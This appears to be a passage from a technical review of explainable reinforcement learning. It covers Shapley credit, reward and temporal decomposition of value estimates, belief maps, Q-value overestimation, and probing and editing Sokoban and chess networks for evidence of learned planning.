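| Junction | Credit for the turn taken | Credit for the return achieved | Credit for the return predicted |
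|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 for each feature | 0 for each feature | −0.25 for each feature |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 for each feature | +2.5 for each feature | +0.25 for each feature |

*Credit for the turn* is calculated by hiding parts of the sign and averaging the car's behaviour over the junctions that match the visible parts. With the whole sign hidden, the car turns right with probability 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance alone identifies the junction and raises that probability to 1, so each feature gets half of the increase, or 0.25.

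*Credit for the return achieved* also depends on what the car would do with part of the sign hidden. At the first junction, the car earns 8 whichever way it turns, so neither feature gets any credit. At the second, a car that couldn't see the sign would go off the map half the time, and its average return would be 4. Seeing the sign raises the return to 9, and each feature gets half of the increase, or 2.5.

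For *credit for the return predicted*, the car drives as usual and an observer estimates its return from part of the sign. With no information about the sign, the observer's best estimate is 8.5. Learning either feature of the first sign lowers the estimate to 8, so both features get negative credit.

The first sign therefore determines the turn but has no effect on the return. The −0.25 means that the sign predicts a lower-than-average return, not that it harms the car.

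Several researchers had applied Shapley values to value functions to explain agents, and the 2023 paper uses noughts and crosses to show why this fails. An optimal player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the opponent's two marks matter because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block. If credit is assigned for the return the player actually achieves, most of it correctly goes to those marks.

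Crediting features for an agent's choice of action can also mislead. In one small grid, Beechey and colleagues found that the horizontal coordinate raised the probability of the best action more than the vertical coordinate did, though both contributed equally to the return. The horizontal coordinate also raised the probability of the worst action.

All these results depend on how the missing features are filled in. Even if the car's program reads only the arrow, the distance gets +0.25 for the first turn, because at the junctions the car visits, the distance reveals which way the arrow points. Beechey and colleagues prefer this way of filling in features, but they also describe one that treats the features as independent, which gives the arrow the full 0.5 and the distance 0. But the second method runs the policy on signs that don't exist, such as one that points left at 10 miles, and a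 neural network's response to an impossible input may mean little. Neither method reveals the internal computation, and the 2025 paper warns against reading Shapley values as a description of an agent's reasoning.

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Minesweeper on a grid of 16 squares has 65,536 combinations, which is close to the limit for exact calculation, according to the 2025 paper. Larger tasks need estimates, which are the subject of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Averaging the credit for an action over all the states an agent visits doesn't give a useful summary, because the average is always zero. In the car example, each feature's credit for turning right is +0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Researchers can instead apply Shapley values to measures of behaviour over many episodes.

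Even correct values are easy to misinterpret. The 2023 paper accidentally swapped the credit for two coordinates in a taxi task and gave a plausible explanation of the swapped numbers. The 2025 paper corrects the error and attributes the faulty explanation to looking at only some combinations of features.

### Whether a value estimate is the agent's reason

One can test whether an estimate is a reason for an action by changing the estimate and seeing whether the action changes. If the delivery vehicle ignored its safety component, it would value A at 7 and B at 10, so it would take B. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total uses its Q-values to decide, so an explanation that quotes them describes the decision correctly. The exception is a random move made to explore, because the estimates are not a reason for it.

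An agent's value estimates can help explain its choice even when they are wrong. The strategy-game agent predicted exaggerated penalties, but those penalties were part of the totals it compared. The same is true of the HRA agent that walked into the wall. Reward bars can therefore explain a choice accurately but predict its results poorly, and people who see them need to know whether they are being offered an explanation or a prediction.

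An actor-critic agent, by contrast, can act without its critic, which is used during training. Suppose the cleaning robot is still learning and goes right one time in five, so its critic values the starting square at 6.83. A wet trip returns 1.83 less than that, so training makes going right less likely.

Dividing the critic's estimate by reward type explains this change in more detail. The estimate of 6.83 is the sum of 7.63 from the charger and −0.80 from the puddle. The wet trip brought 9 from the charger, which is 1.37 more than predicted, and −4 from the puddle, which is 3.20 less than predicted. The puddle is therefore why training turned the robot away from that route. The estimate explains the training signal, but it explains the robot's present choice only indirectly, because the robot would still go up if someone deleted the critic after training.

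In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) add separate value estimates to actor-critic algorithms to help designers find out why learning fails. A finished agent's critic isn't the one that produced the earlier training signals, so explaining those signals requires saved copies of the critic from during training or a log of its estimates.

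The actor and critic aren't always fully separate. When they share most of a network, as in Greydanus and colleagues' Atari agents, training the critic also changes the layers the actor uses. Leela uses its value output directly when it searches. Whether a critic's estimate is a reason for an action therefore depends on how the program chooses its actions. An influence predictor's output is never a reason, because the agent doesn't use it.

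### When the reward types are not what the agent has learned

Even for an agent that acts on its Q-values, the length of a minimal sufficient explanation depends partly on how finely the designer divided the reward into types. Suppose the designer of the delivery vehicle had split safety into pedestrians and other vehicles, and A had an advantage of 2.5 in each. The total would be the same, and the vehicle would make the same choice. But the explanation would need both advantages to outweigh the disadvantage of 3, and it would list both fuel and the goal as critical disadvantages.

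If two components each received half of every reward, they would add up correctly, but the division would be useless because their bars would always be identical. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) notes that many valid divisions carry no new information, and describes a way to learn components that an agent can collect independently of one another. This makes the division less arbitrary, but people still have to work out what each component stands for. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gets readable names by giving a language model the reward function's code and asking it to divide the reward into named parts. The names come from the code and a description of the system, so they may not match any distinction the agent has learned.

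A label can also name the reward correctly but mislead readers about what the agent recognises. If the cleaning robot has a camera and every puddle it met in training lay on dark tiles, its puddle component might be low for any dark tile, wet or dry. A bar labelled "puddle" would correctly show that the robot avoids the tile because it predicts a puddle penalty, but a reader might conclude that the robot can recognise water. Testing the robot on a dry dark tile would show whether it is responding to the tile's darkness instead.

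Anderson and colleagues address part of this problem by making a separate saliency map for each reward bar. Lu and colleagues train a filter for each type of reward that keeps only the parts of the state needed to predict it, and they encourage the filters to keep different information. Both methods connect a reward to features, but they still start from a division of the reward.

An agent may also learn distinctions that match no type of reward. In Breakout, points come from hitting bricks, so a division by reward type would have no bar for the tunnel behind the wall, even if the agent had learned to treat the tunnel as important. In chess with a single reward for the result, dividing by reward type leaves the value estimate unchanged, but the estimate can still be divided by future time step.

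## Value estimates divided by future time step

A chess program rewarded only for the result may give the same value to a quick win that is far from certain and a slow win that is nearly guaranteed, because its value estimate combines the size, probability and timing of future rewards in a single number. Splitting the estimate into the contributions from each future time step recovers the timing.

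Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up or down. The lower path has four coins worth 1 each, and the upper path has a treasure chest worth 4. If the first move is step 0, the drone collects one coin in each of steps 1 to 4, or the chest in step 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two actions have these values:

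| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both paths have a total undiscounted reward of 4, so the lower one has a higher value only because its rewards come sooner. Someone who saw only the Q-values might think the lower path held slightly more treasure. Splitting the values by type of reward would identify the coins and the chest, but it would not show why four coins have a higher value than a chest worth the same amount.

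### One output for each future reward

Towers and colleagues propose Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), in which a Q-network outputs N + 1 numbers for each action instead of the usual one. The first N numbers are the expected rewards for the next N steps, and the last covers all later rewards.

xᵢ(s, a) = E[γⁱrₜ₊ᵢ], for i from 0 to N − 1

x_N(s, a) = E[sum of γⁱrₜ₊ᵢ over all i ≥ N]

Both averages assume that the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The list always adds up to the Q-value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This rule is called the linearity of expectation, and it holds even when one reward depends on another, for example when the drone can reach the second coin only by passing the first. The agent adds up the list for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

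A Q-value can't be converted back into a list of expected rewards for each future time step, because different lists can produce the same value. A Q-value of 3.52, for example, could come from four coins or from a single reward of 3.52 on the first move. A network therefore has to learn the list.

The learning targets follow from the definition. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ and receives the reward r. A reward that was i steps away from s is only i − 1 steps away from s′, so the prediction made in s′ supplies the target for the prediction made in s:

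- The target for x₀ is r.
- The target for xᵢ is γxᵢ₋₁(s′, a′), for i from 1 to N − 1.
- The target for x_N is γ[x_N₋₁(s′, a′) + x_N(s′, a′)].

Here a′ is the action with the highest total in s′. Each prediction for s′ shifts one position later in the target for s. The last two entries merge because a reward N − 1 steps away from s′ is N steps away from s, so it belongs in the remainder. If the episode ends at s′, every target except the first is zero.

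When N = 4, one move down leaves the drone one move away from the first coin, so the list is 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, with a remainder of 0. Shifting this list and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, with a remainder of 0.81, as in the table.

Training compares the prediction and the target at each position. Towers and colleagues also tried comparing only the totals, as ordinary Q-learning does, and the network did not learn the correct lists. This is expected, since every list with the right total would have the same error.

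Long tasks need long lists, so the method can also combine several steps into one entry. With two groups of two steps and a remainder, the drone's list for going down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81, and the list for going up becomes 0, 0 and 3.26. Groups of five steps cover 30 steps in six entries instead of 30, but they don't show when within each group a reward should arrive.

### What retrained Atari agents predicted

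Towers and colleagues used published Atari agents as teachers. A new agent with the longer output first learned from a million recorded steps of its teacher's play, then from four million steps of its own, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's choices. In one set of runs with N = 25, the new agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for their teachers. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary agent, and changing the length of the list from 5 to 25 rewards made little difference to the scores.

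The totals also came close to the teachers' Q-values. Towers concludes that the new agent can either replace the old one or be used to explain it. Replacing it is safer, because two agents can predict the same total but different reward timing. The new agent's list therefore doesn't show how the old agent's estimate arose, especially if that estimate was wrong.

The lists most directly show when an agent predicts rewards. For one Space Invaders screen, an agent with N = 40 predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits a game in which the player can shoot only periodically. The first two predictions were concentrated around steps 6 and 15, but the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. These agents learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. Where the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the expected reward at a step, with the discount removed, is the predicted probability of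 receiving a reward. However, because of the clipping, the forecast doesn't show whether a reward is small or large.

Over an episode, the predicted rewards move towards the present "like waves", as Towers puts it. He also had a language model write summaries of the predictions. People who read these summaries identified an agent's goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Researchers can also make a separate saliency map for each predicted reward. On one Breakout screen, the map for the next step's reward centred on the ball, and the map for the reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks. That seems sensible, since the ball determines the next hit and the remaining bricks limit what the agent can score later. But on a screen from the end of an episode, the ball mattered more for the distant reward than for the near one. Towers and colleagues could not explain this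 reversal, and it is a reason not to generalise about the agent from the first screen.

Subtracting one action's list of predicted rewards from another's shows how their expected consequences differ over time. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the predicted reward came early if the agent fired and slightly later if it waited, and then the two forecasts became almost the same. If the agent waited, it would probably fire a moment later. In River Raid, the choice between left and right changed the expected reward in the near future from 0.2 to 0.8, but these forecasts also slowly converged.

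### Forecasts from a separate explainer

Some questions about the future are not about reward. A taxi passenger might want to know when the taxi will stop for fuel. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the agent's policy as it is and train separate explainers to predict any outcome a user defines. The expected outcome h steps after taking action a in state s is

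O_h(s, a) = E[outcome at step h, if the policy chooses every action after a]

If the outcome is an event, scored 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at that step.

The explainers learn these numbers using an algorithm from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*. It keeps a separate value estimate for each horizon, meaning the number of future steps included in the total. The estimate for h steps learns from the estimate for h − 1:

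Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α[o + γQ_h₋₁(s′, a′) − Q_h(s, a)]

Here o is the outcome just observed, a′ is an action chosen by the policy, and Q₀ is always zero. De Asis and colleagues designed the algorithm to make learning more stable, since no estimate is used to update itself. It also shows when outcomes are expected, because subtracting the estimate for one horizon from the estimate for the next leaves the estimated outcome of a single step.

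For example, if the cleaning robot goes right into the puddle, its total discounted reward is −4 over one step and 5 over two. Dividing the difference of 9 by the discount factor of 0.9 gives the charger's reward of 10 at the second move.

The action a′ must come from the policy being explained. De Asis and colleagues also describe a version for choosing actions, in which each horizon has its own best action. With a horizon of two steps, the robot would go right, because going up would earn nothing in that time. The forecast would then describe a shortsighted robot rather than the one that takes the dry route.

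TRD can learn single-step outcomes directly from another policy's experience because its shifted targets use one move at a time. Ruggeri and colleagues learn totals first because they believe this kind of direct learning is impossible. Their objection holds for a method that waits h steps and records what happened, but not for TRD, so the two methods are closer than their argument implies. TRD also reports a remainder, whereas the explainers leave out everything beyond their horizon. If each outcome lies between −1 and 1, the omitted value can be as large as γᴴ/(1 − γ), where H is the horizon. For 30 steps, that is 0.42 with γ = 0.9 but 74 with γ = 0.99.

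The test was a small taxi game in which each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic, which wastes the fuel. With 10 units, the explainers predicted that the taxi would probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at about step 9 or 10. With 9 units, they predicted refuelling between steps 4 and 12, a pickup from step 18 and a drop-off between steps 23 and 29. One unit of fuel therefore changed the strategy, which a single Q-value would not have shown.

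In another state, the policy chose to go south, although the predicted chance of the taxi running out of fuel at step 6 was about 50%. In the forecast, the pickup is at step 2 and the drop-off at step 7, which leaves six moves. The chance that traffic blocks at least one of them is 47%. Going east meant refuelling first, but the taxi could also run out of fuel on that longer trip, and by step 29 the predicted total was clearly higher for going south. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that designers could use such forecasts to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

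The game is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities. The mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, and Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable. But the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose, and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it did not choose. A contrastive explanation needs estimates for both. Each explainer trained on five million steps, ten times as many as the policy.

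### Why not simulate the future

Ruggeri and colleagues train their explainers on real moves to predict each future step directly. They give two reasons for not learning a model of the environment and running the policy in it instead. First, small mistakes accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, independently, it gets all of 30 steps right only 55% of the time. Second, a limited number of sampled trajectories leaves out some of the possible futures.

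This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the estimate for each horizon is still learned from the estimate for a shorter one. The explainers mostly underestimated the probabilities of events. Ruggeri and colleagues attribute this to estimates that started at zero, whose errors carried over to longer horizons.

Their objection is stronger against methods that show only one future. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the most likely trajectory under the agent's policy with the most likely one under a policy built from the user's question. In the taxi game with 10 units of fuel, the most likely trip has no traffic on any of its eight moves, which happens only 43% of the time. *TalkToAgent* also takes the timing of rewards from the most probable simulated trajectory. This avoids retraining the agent, but it requires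 a simulator and leaves out the other futures.

### Maps of expected future states

An explanation can also describe the states an action should lead to, instead of predicting rewards or chosen events. Saulières counts 16 works that explain actions this way, compared with 10 that use rewards. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020), an agent learns a "belief map", which gives the expected number of times it will take each action in each state, with later visits discounted.

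The map for the cleaning robot's first move up contains 1 for that move, then 0.9 and 0.81 for the two moves along the top row, and 0.729 for the move down to the charger. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that move and adding the results gives the Q-value, 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. The map shows where the value comes from, but it indicates timing only through the discount, because without discounting every move on the route would have an entry of 1.

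The map H learns at the same time as the Q-values, using the same moves:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

In this rule, 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. Yau and colleagues prove that the Q-values and the maps always agree if both are tables that start at zero. But both can still be wrong. After the robot's fourth trip, when its Q-value for going up is 0.46, the map's entry for the last move is 0.046, although the true figure is 0.729. Yau and colleagues cannot guarantee agreement for neural networks, which start from random values.

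They argue that no one can produce such a map from a trained agent's Q-values. Their proof uses two routes to the same reward, like the drone's two paths without discounting. Both paths have a value of 4, and that number doesn't show which one the drone will take.

The proof shows that the future an agent expects can't be read from its values alone, but a forecast can still be learned later from new experience, as Ruggeri and colleagues do. Such a forecast can't recover which futures went into the estimates during training, and these can differ from what the policy does now. Recovering them requires the training data. In blackjack, for example, Yau and colleagues trained one agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. Its map gave too much weight to going over 21 after drawing a card, which explained why the agent stopped drawing early. Simulating new hands would show how often the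 agent goes over 21, but not the mistaken estimate that made it stop early.

The maps and the simulated futures also differed in a game where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The game has no randomness, so repeating a run always gave the same trajectory, but the map was spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent received only rough measurements of the cart and pole, so it couldn't tell many different situations apart.

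The main limitation is size. The robot can move from five squares and has four actions, so each of its 20 maps has 20 entries. A game screen has far too many states for this, so Yau and colleagues suggest instead mapping a few concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess.

### Comparing predictions with what arrives

People can check forecasts for single steps sooner and in more detail than Q-values. If an agent predicts a reward in six steps, they can see after six steps whether the reward arrived. A Q-value can only be compared with the whole return, and the total may be right even when the timing is wrong. For example, a list that put all of the drone's 3.52 on the first move would have the right total but the wrong value for that step.

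As with AlphaGo's 70% estimate, a single outcome is not enough to judge a forecast. Predictions of 80% should come true in about 160 of 200 cases. The agent must also follow the policy that the forecast describes. Ordinary play tests only the forecasts for the actions the agent takes, so testing the others requires forcing it to take them, usually in a simulator. Towers and colleagues compared their agents' scores and total Q-values with those of the original agents, but this does not test the timing of the predicted rewards.

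*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) describes an early check of this kind. A robot followed the walls of a small pen with a lamp at one side. It learned 2,160 predictions about its sensors and the features computed from them, over periods from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. The researchers compared the predictions with what the sensors later recorded. The predicted light level rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it moved away, and when averaged over 100 laps, the predictions closely matched what followed. The predictions became poor for a while when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors.

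Modayil and colleagues also used all the data to calculate the best predictions possible with the same features. The learned predictions came close to these by the end, so most of the remaining error came from the features rather than from too little training.

Q-learning agents often overestimate the returns they will receive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) compared a standard deep Q-learning agent's value estimates with the discounted returns it actually received in six Atari games. The estimates were consistently too high, sometimes by a very large amount.

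Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, explain that the error comes from taking the maximum of uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. Q-learning then uses this inflated number to update the estimates for earlier states. Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the error by training two sets of Q-values, using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. Their agent outperformed the 2015 method in 47 of 57 Atari games.

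TRD does not prevent this error, because it also selects the action with the highest total when it computes its targets. But it could help someone locate the error. If the next few rewards match their predictions but the remainder is much too large, the error is in the estimate of later rewards.

### An average of two futures

Even a perfectly accurate forecast can mislead people who read it as a plan. Suppose an agent will receive a single reward of 10, equally likely to come at step 2 or step 8. Without discounting, its forecast shows 5 at each of these steps, though no run contains a reward of 5. An agent certain to receive 5 at both steps would have the same forecast.

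The taxi with 10 units of fuel is a real example. Its forecast gives a high probability to an early pickup and some probability to refuelling. The taxi usually completes the trip without refuelling and heads for the gas station only if traffic delays it early on, so the forecast doesn't mean that it plans to do both. Yau and colleagues' maps for another taxi task also overlaid several possible routes at first, then showed only one as the taxi approached its goal.

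Towers et al. and Ruggeri et al. both propose predicting the full range of possible outcomes instead of the average. For the agent with one reward of 10, this would show a 50% chance of 10 at step 2 and a 50% chance of 10 at step 8. It would rule out the two rewards of 5 but wouldn't show whether the agent can receive both rewards, exactly one of them or neither. That requires a forecast of how outcomes at different steps are related, or examples of complete trajectories.

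### Accurate forecasts that play no part in the choice

Ruggeri and colleagues' explainers and the belief maps, like the influence predictors, play no part in the agent's choices, so even a perfect forecast from them would not be the agent's reason for acting. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) raise this objection to explaining an agent's preference with forecasts that it may not consider.

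One solution builds the forecasts into the decision. One part of the network predicts quantities that people understand, such as a lander's future engine use, its change in tilt and whether it will land safely. A second part calculates the Q-value from these predictions alone, so a forecast of heavy engine use can affect the choice of action. The method can also calculate how much each prediction contributed to the difference between two actions' Q-values. The designer has to choose suitable quantities in advance, and the predictions can still be inaccurate.

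TRD falls somewhere in between, because its agent uses the predicted rewards, but only their sum. Moving 0.5 from step 1 to step 4 in the drone's list for going down would leave the total at 3.52, and the drone would still go down. The earlier arrival of the coins explains why training gave that path a higher value, but the drone compares only the totals, 3.52 and 3.26, when it chooses.

A policy can also predict its own actions without using those predictions to choose what to do. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) trains a policy to output a short sequence of actions. Training adjusts the first action to perform well in the task and the rest to match what the policy will do later. Users can check this short-term plan against the agent's next moves, but a correct plan does not show that the later actions in it influenced the first.

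## Plans found inside the network and checked against later actions

An agent's network may contain predictions of its later actions even if nobody trained it to output them. To look for these predictions, researchers can automatically label each step of a recorded trajectory with what happened afterward, such as the action the agent took ten steps later. They can then train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict these labels from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the probe succeeds, the activations already contained information about what the agent would do later.

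On the six squares, for example, each square's label could be the direction in which the cleaning robot next moves onto it. At the start of a dry trip, the labels are "up" for the top left square, "right" for the top middle and top right, "down" for the charger, and "never" for the starting square and the puddle. After the first move, the top left square's label also becomes "never", because the robot won't return to it. The labels describe what the robot did, whether or not it was the right thing to do.

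### A plan and a habit

A network's activations can contain information about future actions without containing a plan. Suppose the cleaning robot is in a winding corridor with only one way forward, and its policy is a list of which way to go from each square. Its activations have to identify the square it is on. A probe that reads the square from them can perfectly predict the turn ten steps later, because there is only one route. The robot computes nothing about that turn until it gets there.

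Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Getting from a successful probe to that conclusion takes three steps:

1. *Decodable:* a probe can read later actions from the present activations, and does so better than a probe that sees only the network's input.
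2. *Used:* changing those activations changes what the agent does.
3. *Planned:* the network works out a route before acting on it, and revises the route if it would turn out badly.

The robot in the corridor can pass the first test. If it sees through a camera, a simple probe may fail to work out the square from the raw pixels but succeed with the activations. The robot might also seem to pass the second test. The probe actually found the robot's position, so an edit meant to change a later turn could make the robot act as if it were on another square.

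No experiment in this corridor could establish the third step, because there is only one route, and a robot that planned would behave the same way as one that followed its list. Telling them apart requires changing the task, for example by adding a second route and blocking the first one far ahead but in view of the camera. A robot that planned could then change course at once, while one that followed its list would walk up to the obstacle.

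### What the probes read in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards, without a model of the game or a built-in search program. Its network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

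The researchers gave every square two labels. One is the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". For a square whose memory contains the list of numbers g, the probe computes a score for each label k:

score(k) = wₖ · g

Here wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has only 160 weights, so it can compute little about the future on its own.

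Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A high score for "up" means the probe finds most of the squares labelled "up" and is usually right when it predicts "up". The scores below are ranges over the four directions, for probes on the network's second layer and for baseline probes that saw the board instead of the activations.

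| What the probe sees | Next move onto the square | Next push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for that square | 0.82–0.83 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Activations for a 3 × 3 patch | 0.86–0.87 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Board contents of that square | 0–0.23 | 0–0.31 |
| Board contents of a 3 × 3 patch | 0.33–0.35 | 0.40–0.42 |

Most of the computation needed to predict these moves clearly happens in the network. But the baseline is easy to beat, because a probe that receives only nine squares has no information about a target on the other side of the board. The comparison supports the first step but does not show whether the network reached its predictions by planning.

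Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict a more obvious target, the agent's actions one to ten steps later. These probes took a whole layer's memory as input and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than the baseline. The agent apparently stores its future as a map of routes, without recording when it will follow them. The map shows which way a box will leave a square but often not which box the agent will push first. If the researchers had tested only the action ten steps later, they might have concluded that the network contained little information about the agent's future.

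### More time before the first move

If the network works out its routes step by step, extra computation should improve them. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which let the network run 15 more times per episode. The board did not change during the pause, but the routes that the probes decoded predicted the agent's later actions steadily better.

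The decoded routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first route sent a box down a short corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few runs of the network, a longer route replaced it. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the agent found a way around it, but when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it sometimes kept to the old one. Routes from boxes to targets appeared even on boards with no agent, where there was no later behaviour to predict.

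These are selected examples, mostly from levels the researchers designed by hand. Their corridor levels are a more systematic test. Each has a box next to a target at the corridor's entrance, and a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent has to push that box aside and go in.

The agent needed a longer pause for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no pause when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 and three when it was 14. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end during the pause, and the agent's first planned push changed once the path reached the entrance. A fixed reaction to the box at the entrance would not explain why the corridor's length mattered. This is evidence for the third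 step, because the network seems to have computed a consequence before acting.

### Editing the route

To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe's weights for a label also give a direction in which to change the activations, so adding wₖ to a square's memory should make the network treat the square as if it had label k:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe weights for "never" along the short route and the probe weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

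| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained | Agent's path: untrained | Box's route: trained | Box's route: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained weights worked surprisingly often, so disturbing the network along the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The trained weights did much better in every layer, with the largest difference for the box's route in the third layer. This supports the second step.

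But an edit to a nearby square might only steer the next move. A harder test used 200 levels similar to the corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without a pause. In one version, the researchers edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, to represent the agent stepping through it later. When made in the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the box aside first and solve the level. Information about a later step had changed an earlier one, as expected if the agent was planning.

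### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and could read its routes without a probe. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In many of them, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 59 channels that store routes for boxes or the agent. Some of these hold long-term routes, so the network can store the paths of two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

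The researchers erased what each group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of route channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 of them at random still lowered the share by 41.3%.

For agent movements, editing these channels also changed the agent's next action more reliably than editing with probes, succeeding 53.2% of the time compared with 20.7%. For box movements, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the route. Its weights can therefore be a poor guide to what the network uses.

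The strongest evidence for the third step comes from the connections between channels. Routes start at the boxes and the targets, and each run of the network extends them by a few squares from both ends. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another can replace it. When two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains active. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

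The researchers also found why the agent prefers short routes. The network usually picks a short route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The numbers in the route channels do not represent length, which counts against the idea that the network compares the routes' returns. The agent loses a little reward with every step, so return explains why training favoured short routes, but not how the network picks one.

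Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. Its goal here is close to the one the reward specifies. The network is small, and its memory is laid out like the game board, which suits this kind of search. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network without memory, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic task.

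### Look-ahead in chess

A year earlier, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, had looked for something similar in Leela's policy network, run without its usual search program. This version of the network was trained to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, so it learned from examples of look-ahead, whereas the Sokoban agent learned only from rewards.

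The test used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. The labels came from the best line of play in each puzzle, not from games that Leela played. A probe was 92% accurate at predicting where the player's second move would land, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

To test whether the network used this information, Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in a middle layer, on the square where the second move would land, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the less relevant squares averaged 0.55. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the second move's square to the first move's. Removing this one connection,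 out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

This supports the first two steps but covers only a single line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela also considers alternatives. Disrupting the squares that matter to one line often led the network to choose another. Cruz could also decode the opponent's replies, but replacing the activations on those squares gave no clear evidence that the network used the replies directly, so only the first step has firm support for them.

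A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Probes could still decode the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found also still made the correct first move less likely.

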